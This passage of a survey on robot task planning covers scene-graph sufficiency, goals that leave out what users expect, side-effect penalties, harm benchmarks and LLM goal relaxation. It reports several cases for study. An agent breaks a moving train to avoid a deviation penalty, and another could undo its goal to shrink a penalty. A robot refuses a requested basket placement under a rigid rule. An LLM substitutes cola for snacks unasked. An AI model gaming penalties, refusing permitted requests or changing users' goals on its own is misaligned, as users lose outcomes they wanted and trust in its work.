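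The goal pictures include most of what the relations leave out, such as the arm's pose, the background and the position of every object in view. However, SAGE makes each one by editing a new camera picture, so anything that doesn't have to move appears where it is now. If somebody has moved the lamp, the goal picture shows it in its new place, while the user's old photograph would no longer match the scene. The arm's pose may help, because each picture is only one step ahead. Shadows seem to matter little, since removing them made no noticeable difference.

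The user still doesn't specify the exact placement. The formulas place the cup where the demonstrators tended to put it. The handle points the same way as in the library picture, which the system chooses by how well the boxes match.

### Possible on the graph, impossible on the table

A plan can also fail because the relations leave out geometry. Suppose the user wants eight cups on the plate, standing upright and side by side. Her goal lists on(cup1, plate) to on(cup8, plate), and a planner that works only with relations will plan eight picks and eight placements. But a 12-centimetre plate can hold at most seven cups with 4-centimetre bases, even without handles.

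Seven cups fit on the plate in only one pattern, with one in the centre and six in a ring around it. If the robot puts the first cup 3 centimetres from the centre, which on(cup1, plate) allows, the seventh will no longer fit. The user may not care where any cup stands, but the robot has to choose their positions carefully to reach her goal.

Reach causes the same kind of failure. In the model used in *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning*, a robot can pick up an object if they are in the same part of a room and the robot isn't carrying too much. A mug at the back of a deep shelf can meet these conditions even if the robot's arm is too short to reach it.

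Systems that produce placements directly can make similar mistakes. *ReRef-3D* (2026), a benchmark for placing objects in 3D scenes according to descriptions, reports that one model, LL3DA, often satisfied the stated relation with an invalid placement.

The usual remedy is to check geometry during planning. Jiao and colleagues store each object's shape in their graphs, which can be used to repair a goal that doesn't fit in a cabinet. One object can support another only if the combined centre of mass of the upper object and everything standing on it lies above the area where the two objects overlap. A second calculation moves objects apart until none intersect. In a simulated test, their robot laid a bottle on its side in a drawer so that a large box would fit too. A graph that recorded only in(bottle, drawer) would be the same whether the bottle was upright or on its side.

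These checks need the shapes and positions of objects that the goal may never mention. Such details can determine whether the robot is able to reach the goal, even when they aren't needed to judge whether the goal has been met.

### When a scene graph is sufficient for planning

The paper on scene-graph sufficiency examines how much a planner can leave out of a graph without producing plans that fail. It starts from the most detailed graph available and simplifies it by deleting objects or merging neighbouring places. Let κ be the simplification, and let f(s, u) be the state that results from taking action u in state s. Two conditions guarantee that any plan found on the simplified graph also works on the detailed one.

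The first is that actions have predictable results on the simplified graph. If two states look the same after simplification, they must still look the same after the robot takes the same action in both:

if κ(s) = κ(s′), then κ(f(s, u)) = κ(f(s′, u))

The second is that the simplified graph keeps everything needed to judge success. Let T be the set of all runs that complete the task, where a run is a sequence of states and actions, and let c be the simplification applied to a whole run. Then

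c⁻¹(c(T)) = T

This means that if two runs look the same after simplification, either both complete the task or neither does.

The paper's example is a robot that has to bring a mug to a desk without entering a certain place. The building has three rooms divided into six places, p1 to p6. The mug is in p1, the robot and the desk are in p6, and the robot must avoid p4. Four simplified graphs show what can go wrong:

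| Simplification | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the desk | Fails the second condition, because the graph can't show whether the mug is on the desk |
| Merge all six places | Fails the first, because the graph can't show whether the mug is close enough to pick up |
| Merge p2, p3, p4 and p5 | Fails the second, because the graph can't show whether the robot entered p4 |
| Merge p2, p3 and p5 | Meets both conditions |

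On the last graph, the planner finds a plan with six actions. The robot moves to the merged place and then to p1, picks up the mug, goes back the same way and puts the mug on the desk.

The two conditions don't guarantee that the planner will find a plan whenever one exists. A simplified graph has broader actions, such as "move to the merged place", that each stand for a series of smaller ones. The paper therefore also requires that the task be possible with the broad actions if it is possible with the small ones.

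The paper doesn't apply these conditions to exact placement or size, but they describe both losses well if the detailed state includes every object's pose and the simplification keeps only relations. The simplification fails the second condition when the user wants a handle on the right, because two final scenes with the handle in different directions have the same graph, and only one of them is what she wants. It fails the first condition when a plate holds six cups, which could be in a ring around an empty centre or spread unevenly. The relations are identical in both arrangements, but placing a seventh cup works only with the ring.

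The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the detailed graph. If that graph ignores the length of the robot's arm, a plan can pass every test and still fail in the kitchen. The theory also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the robot carries out its whole plan without looking again. The paper suggests checking a simplified graph by searching for two runs that look the same in it, where one succeeds and the other fails. It leaves algorithms for building the smallest sufficient graph to future work.

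## Relations the user expects but did not state

A goal stated as object relations omits exact positions and also some relations the user expects, such as the lamp staying on the table. The goal for a slightly harder task omits several more.

### Five plans for one goal

This time the user's cup is on a shelf and her napkin is lying on the plate. In PDDL, the problem is:

```
(:objects cup plate napkin lamp table shelf floor)
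(:init (on cup shelf) (on napkin plate)
       (on plate table) (on lamp table)
       (handempty))
(:goal (on cup plate))
```

The robot carries one object at a time, can't lift anything that has another object on it, and can put the cup on the plate only when the plate is empty. So it has to move the napkin first. The shortest plans take four steps: pick up the napkin, put it somewhere, pick up the cup, and put it on the plate. There are four such plans, one for each place the napkin can go. The last row below is a longer plan that also moves the plate.

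| Napkin ends up on | Plate ends up on | Steps | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | table | 4 | Fine |
| shelf | table | 4 | Annoyed, if she can't reach the shelf |
| floor | table | 4 | The napkin is dirty |
| lamp | table | 4 | Alarmed, if the lamp is hot |
| table | shelf | 6 | She wanted the cup on the table |

All five plans satisfy on(cup, plate). Minimising the number of steps does not favour the table over the floor, and minimising time may well favour the floor, because the robot only has to open its gripper.

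A photograph of the table as she likes it, with the cup on the plate and the napkin beside it, would rule out the last four outcomes, though it would also specify irrelevant details such as the arm's pose. But if she took the photograph while the napkin was in the wash, a robot that compares images could match the photograph better by dropping the napkin on the floor, out of view. The relational goal neither rewards nor penalises this.

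### Predicting what stays the same

The napkin problem resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described and named in 1969, but the frame problem concerns prediction. A logical description of an action has to specify both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The seven objects and surfaces above allow 42 possible `on` facts. Putting the napkin on the floor makes one of them true, and a naive description would need a separate statement for each of the 41 that stay the same.

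STRIPS avoids those statements by assuming that any fact an action doesn't list stays the same. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) calls this the frame assumption. With it, the planner correctly predicts all five outcomes, including the one with the napkin on the floor, but it has no information about which facts *ought* to stay the same.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people who specify a task usually remember to say what the robot should do but forget the much larger set of things it should leave alone.

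The two questions are connected in practice, because a planner can deliberately preserve a relation only if it can predict which actions would change it. Suppose the robot's elbow knocks the lamp off the table as the robot reaches for the shelf. If the written effects of `pick` don't include this, the planner wrongly predicts that the lamp will stay on the table. Adding `on(lamp, table)` to the goal wouldn't change the plan, though a robot that checked its goal at the end could detect the mistake and pick the lamp up. Klassen and colleagues point out that people usually write planning models for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that underspecified goals may become an important issue for future symbolic planners.

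### Other things equal

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argue that a goal is better understood as one preference among many than as a full account of success, which is how planners usually treat it. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has them also differ in how long it took, how good the bananas are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel, so many outcomes that satisfy the goal are worse for the monkey than many that don't.

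Their definition splits each outcome into two parts: whether a proposition γ is true, and everything else, written r here. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, r) is at least as good as (not γ, r)

for every r that is possible both with γ and without it. In other words, the person never prefers γ to be false when other things are equal.

On this reading, on(cup, plate) means that if the napkin is on the table either way, the user would rather have the cup on the plate than on the shelf. It doesn't mean that she would accept the napkin being on the floor in order to have the cup on the plate, because that comparison changes the napkin's position as well as the cup's.

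Such a preference settles little in the napkin problem. The napkin starts on the plate, and the cup can't go there too, so the robot can't reach the goal with everything else equal. Strictly read, the goal doesn't imply that moving the napkin to the table and fetching the cup is better than doing nothing. That reading seems too weak, since she presumably expects the robot to move a napkin. But it is right that the goal leaves out how much she cares about the things that have to change. Wellman and Doyle likewise conclude that a planner can't always choose rationally without information about the relative strength of competing preferences.

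Another of Wellman and Doyle's examples suggests why a list of extra wishes may not be enough. A person prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise, so neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal by itself. Similarly, the user may like her napkin on the plate until there is a cup to put there. Wellman and Doyle suggest making such a goal conditional, or replacing it with a more basic one, such as staying dry. For the napkin, the more basic goal is probably to keep it clean and within reach, which makes the table a better place for it than the shelf, the floor or the lamp.

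### Freezing the scene or describing all of it

The simplest remedy is to add every relation that holds now to the goal. But then no plan can satisfy the combined goal, because on(cup, shelf) and on(napkin, plate) both hold now and both conflict with on(cup, plate). The robot can easily exempt the cup, since the user named it. To exempt the napkin, it has to work out that the napkin is in the way, and the added relations still don't determine where to put it.

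Freezing causes a different problem when something moves by itself. Shah and colleagues built a simulated room in which a toy train runs along a track. When they penalised an agent for any difference from the starting state, it immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. A household robot with the same penalty would have a reason to stop a clock, because the movement of its hands would also count as a difference.

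The user could instead supply a complete scene graph of the result. She would then have to decide where the napkin goes, and on(napkin, table) would rule out the shelf, the floor and the lamp. But a complete graph is slow to write by hand, and one that software extracts from photographs will probably include accidental relations.

However, even a complete graph specifies only the relations in its vocabulary. A lamp lying on its side with a smashed bulb still satisfies the relation "on the table", and so does a napkin that the robot dropped on the floor and then put back.

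### Conditions that outlast one goal

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes two kinds of condition that apply whatever the robot's current goal is. One of its examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

A `dont-disturb` condition must survive every step. Let W₀ be the facts at the start, Wⱼ the facts after step j of an n-step plan, and θ a choice of objects for the slots in the condition C. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every step j,

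if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ

A `restore` condition has to hold only at the end, and it gives way if the goal G rules it out:

if Cθ is true in W₀, then either Cθ is true in Wₙ or G implies that Cθ is false

A `dont-disturb` condition overrides the goal, so the robot must refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking that condition. The goal overrides a `restore` condition.

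For the user's table, dont-disturb(not on(x, floor)) rules out dropping the napkin. The condition restore(on(x, table)) lets the robot lift the plate but not leave it on the shelf. Both refer to the starting state, so if a spoon is already on the floor, the robot doesn't have to pick it up.

The planner can sometimes keep an action that would otherwise break a condition. In another of Weld and Etzioni's examples, a software agent has to free disk space without losing any file that isn't on a backup tape. It can still delete such a file if it backs the file up first.

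A user who wants everything put back might write restore(on(x, y)). The planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds clean-up steps for whatever that plan disturbed. It can't return the napkin to the plate while the cup is there. When it runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and goes on to the next, though Weld and Etzioni warn that the search might not end. The napkin then stays wherever the first plan left it, perhaps on the lamp, because the condition doesn't specify a second-best place for it.

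Stricter conditions can make the result worse. The notation allows a `dont-disturb` condition that forbids any change to a predicate. If this condition were applied to `on`, the robot could not pick up anything, and the cup would stay on the shelf because the condition overrides the goal.

The main objection is that somebody has to think of the conditions. This is less work than it sounds, because a household writes "nothing new on the floor" once, not with every request. But such rules have exceptions. A robot that follows this one will refuse to put a laundry basket on the floor, even when the user asks it to. Weld and Etzioni also assume that the robot knows the complete starting state, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the scene.

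### Counting side effects

Klassen and colleagues have the planner minimise side effects, so the user doesn't have to list what to protect. In their simplest version, a side effect is any fact that differs between the start and end of the plan when the goal didn't require the change. The planner looks for a plan with as few side effects as possible.

All four short plans for the cup have three side effects: the cup is no longer on the shelf, the napkin is no longer on the plate, and the napkin is somewhere new. The plan that carries the plate to the shelf has five, because the plate also leaves one place and arrives at another. The planner therefore rejects that plan, but it still has no basis for choosing between the table and the floor as a place for the napkin. Klassen and colleagues suggest giving some changes more weight than others, which would work if someone supplied the weights.

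Their more interesting proposal is to consider what other people can still do afterwards. It starts from a list of goals that somebody might pursue next. A plan blocks one of these if the person could have reached it before the robot acted and can't any more. The planner minimises the total weight of blocked goals:

score = Σ w(goal, person) × [1 if the plan blocks the goal for that person, otherwise 0]

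Suppose the list contains the goal that the user wipes her hands on a clean napkin, with a weight of 1. If she can't reach the shelf, putting the napkin there scores 1 and putting it on the table scores 0. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) had already proposed rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible. Klassen and colleagues add that the robot's own abilities are a poor guide to what the user can do, because a tall robot can reach a high shelf that a shorter person can't.

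They tested the idea on an invented problem, in which a truck leaves oil that wild animals can't cross, and on adapted versions of three standard planning domains. These are the totals for the ten distinct problems, leaving out two enlarged copies of one of them:

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Future goals blocked, of 27 | Other agents' plans blocked, of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the usual | 77 | 6 | 40 |
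| Facts changed | 50 | 4 | 33 |
| Future goals blocked | not reported | 1 | not reported |
| Other agents' plans blocked | not reported | not reported | 11 |

Minimising changes helped only a little. In one problem, it reduced the number of changed facts from six to two, but the new plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting future goals directly worked much better, but planning took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

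The researchers supplied the future goals and scored the plans against the same list, so the experiment doesn't test whether a robot can predict what people will want. In a home, people may leave goals off that list. If nobody includes the napkin, or if the model has no predicate for "clean", the method rates putting the napkin on the floor as highly as putting it on the table. The method also accounts only for what people can do immediately after the plan, not for longer sequences of goals.

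Penalties cause other problems outside classical planning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) warns that an agent penalised for departing from what would have happened without it may achieve its goal and then undo the result. For example, a robot that earned its reward the moment the cup touched the plate could put the cup back on the shelf to reduce the penalty. Klassen and colleagues' planner can't do this, because the goal has to hold at the end of the plan. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that penalties based on comparison with the starting state, or with inaction, ignore human preferences and may apply to every side effect, including harmless ones.

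### Clues in the way a room was left

Shah and colleagues try to find out which side effects matter to a particular person. When a robot starts work in someone's home, that person has already been acting there, so the state of the home contains evidence about her preferences. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, she has probably been walking around it.

Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, starts from the state the robot first sees, s₀. It considers possible sets of preferences θ and asks how likely each would have been to produce that state:

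p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past course of events τ that ends in s₀

It picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely, then adds the stated task with an adjustable weight. The robot optimises the sum.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of penalty in small simulated rooms, one for any deviation from the starting state and one for making states harder to reach. Except in an easy version of the battery task, the stated task left out something that the simulated person, Alice, cared about.

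| Room | Penalise deviation | Penalise lost reachability | Infer preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | success | success | success |
| Avoid a moving toy train | failure | success | success |
| Continue collecting apples | failure | failure | success |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, easy version | success with a small penalty | success with a small penalty | success |
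| Keep the train supplied with batteries, hard version | failure | failure | success |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | success | success | failure |

The battery task is the best argument for inference over penalties. Alice wants the robot to use up a battery, and both penalties discourage this. The last room shows a weakness of inference. Alice would never have walked near that vase, so the robot could not tell from its being intact whether she cared about it, and broke it.

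The lamp at the back of the user's table may be like that vase. If she never reaches past it, the fact that it is still standing is weak evidence that she wants it to stand, but the robot's arm may sweep through that space on its way to the shelf. In the vase example, the failure disappeared when the robot didn't assume it knew where Alice had started, because some of her possible paths then went past the vase.

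The robot may also infer that she wants the cup on the shelf and the napkin on the plate, because they were already there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that inferred preferences will usually favour leaving things as they are, while the task requires a change. They suggest separating the inferred task from the inferred conditions, or asking the person about the conflict.

These results are a proof of concept. The rooms were tiny grids, the robot had an exact model of its world, and the researchers chose features such as "number of broken vases" by hand. Without a feature for napkins on the floor, the method couldn't learn that the user objects to them.

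### Tests for harm

Benchmark designers face the same problem when they decide whether a robot that made a mess has succeeded. Batra and colleagues propose that every rearrangement task include a "do no harm" test, and that a robot that fails it score zero. In the simplest version, no object outside the task may move by more than a set amount. Designers could also set separate rules for each object or limit the forces on it.

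The simple form would catch the fallen lamp, but it would reject every successful plan in the napkin problem, because the goal names only the cup and the plate and the robot has to move the napkin. The designer can fix this by counting the napkin as part of the task and testing where it ends up. But the designer then has to decide in advance that the table is acceptable and the floor isn't, so the test still depends on someone anticipating what the user left out of the goal.

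Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, apply a detailed version of this test to 80 simulated household tasks. An attempt counts as harmful if any object other than the target moves more than 1 centimetre or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. If G is 1 when the robot completes the task and C is 1 when it causes harm, the stricter success rate is the average of

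G × (1 − C)

The combined score matters because the separate completion and harm rates don't determine how often a robot completes a task without causing harm. A robot that completes 70% of its attempts and causes harm in 30% could have a strict success rate anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many of the harmful attempts were also completed.

Li and colleagues ran three policies on each task, 20 times in clean scenes and 20 times with 6 to 15 obstacles in the way. Clutter lowered the ordinary success rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, with the best policy falling from 70% to 61%. Collisions with other objects also increased. But the benchmark never requires the robot to move an obstacle, so it doesn't cover cases like the napkin, where the robot can't leave everything alone.

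*ManipScope* (2026) adds the narrower condition that the objects an instruction uses as reference points must stay within 5 centimetres of where they began. If the plate is the reference point for the cup, the robot must not carry the plate to the shelf. But the evaluator records success the first time the robot passes the test, so it can't penalise a robot that then knocks the lamp over while withdrawing its arm.

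A test also doesn't change how the robot behaves unless the policy encounters it in training or the planner includes it in its goal. Otherwise, the robot will make the same mess and receive a lower score.

### Language models that add or relax conditions

A language model could write the missing conditions itself. It has presumably read enough about homes to know that napkins don't belong on floors or hot lamps. Several recent benchmarks examine abilities of this kind:

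- *TaskGround* (2026) introduces FullHome, a set of 400 simulated household tasks. The agent receives a whole home and a request, but no explicit goal or list of relevant objects, so it has to infer the conditions itself. The evaluator checks only the final state in 265 tasks. In the other 135, it also checks how the agent got there.
- *HygieneRoboBench* (2026) tests whether planners respect hygiene conditions and then follow the user's priorities in choosing among the plans that remain.
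- *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) uses 91 hazardous tabletop scenes based on housing and product safety standards and home-insurance surveys. It distinguishes recognising a hazard from avoiding it while carrying out a task.

A model may answer correctly that a napkin on a hot lamp is dangerous and still put one there if nothing prompts it to consider the danger while planning. FullHome's design comes closest to the user's situation because the agent must infer what a request leaves out.

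A model that has learned table manners can still add too many relations, such as left(napkin, plate) when this user doesn't care which side the napkin is on. Common knowledge also doesn't cover private preferences, such as where she keeps used napkins.

A language model can also relax a goal when a planner finds no way to reach it, as in *Context Matters!* (Musumeci, Brienza et al., 2025). The paper defines a relaxed goal as one that is satisfied by every state that satisfies the original. Ways to relax a goal include dropping a predicate, accepting any cup instead of a particular one, and replacing on(x, y) with a broader relation such as supported_by(x, y).

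That last change would suit the user if she insisted on keeping the napkin on the plate, because the robot could then stand the cup on the napkin in two steps and disturb nothing else. But a larger goal set contains more outcomes she might reject. Wellman and Doyle's analysis gives another reason for caution, since someone who wants two things together may not want either alone. For example, a person who asks for a lit candle in a holder doesn't want a lit candle on the tablecloth.

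Musumeci and colleagues tested their system, which used GPT-4o, on 141 tasks in ten simulated buildings. Some tasks were impossible as stated because a necessary object was missing. The system succeeded in 91.7% of tasks when it could relax the goal and 66.9% when it could not. Some of this gain may come from error correction rather than better goals, because each relaxation also gave the system another chance to correct its planning files.

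Success here meant that the planner found a plan that referred to existing objects. Nobody asked users whether they would accept the new goals. In a demonstration with a physical robot, the request was for four snacks for children, but only three were available. The system substituted a can of cola for the fourth, though some parents would have preferred three snacks. The substitution isn't a relaxation by the paper's definition, because a table with four snacks and no cola satisfies the original goal but not the new one.

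### Asking the user

The robot could ask where to put the napkin. The difficulty is recognising that there is something to ask about.

Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, built a system in which a language model looks up objects and relations in a scene graph before deciding whether to act or ask. They ran 400 simulated tabletop trials, 100 with clear instructions and 100 with each of three kinds of ambiguity. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results in percent were:

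| Situation | Recognised the ambiguity | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more objects fit the description | 77 | 51 |
| The object is missing | 96 | 86 |
| The instruction is vague | 99 | 98 |

Across all trials, the system completed 78% of tasks, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. It did worst when several objects fitted the description, and Rana and colleagues suggest this is because the robot can simply pick one and carry on. The robot could do the same with the napkin, since every place to put it leads to a valid plan.

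These questions are about what the user's words refer to. In the napkin problem there is one cup and one plate, and the instruction is clear. The uncertainty appears only when the robot compares its plans and finds four of equal length that differ in where the napkin ends up. A system could ask the user about the difference whenever equally good plans lead to different relations among objects the user didn't mention. None of the systems described here appears to do this. It would produce many pointless questions, such as which of two empty spots on the table to use, unless the robot could estimate which differences matter to the user.

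The trials also don't show how well people would answer the robot's questions, because a program supplied the missing object whenever the robot identified the right kind of ambiguity, regardless of how it worded the question.

A robot that asks for clarification may still have to refuse after the user answers. *CATWAY* (2026), a benchmark of clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions, includes a second round in which the robot has asked for clarification. If the instruction is unsafe, the scripted person insists on it, and the benchmark tests whether the model then goes ahead. Under Weld and Etzioni's ranking it shouldn't, because a `dont-disturb` condition overrides a direct order.

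Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, describe a man who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60, which is only part of what he wants. A good adviser does more than ask a clarifying question. The adviser also explores what would follow from that goal and is willing to challenge it.

A robot can do something similar by stating where its plan will leave things: "The cup will be on the plate and the napkin will be on the lamp." The user would never have thought to forbid putting the napkin on the lamp, but she can reject it when she hears it. The Polaris study, in which people wrote better programs when they could see the robot's plan, gives this idea some support, though it didn't test unstated relations. Stating the outcome works only for consequences that the planner predicts. If the planner doesn't predict that the robot's elbow will knock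 the lamp off the table, the robot will report that the lamp will still be on the table, and the user will approve the plan.
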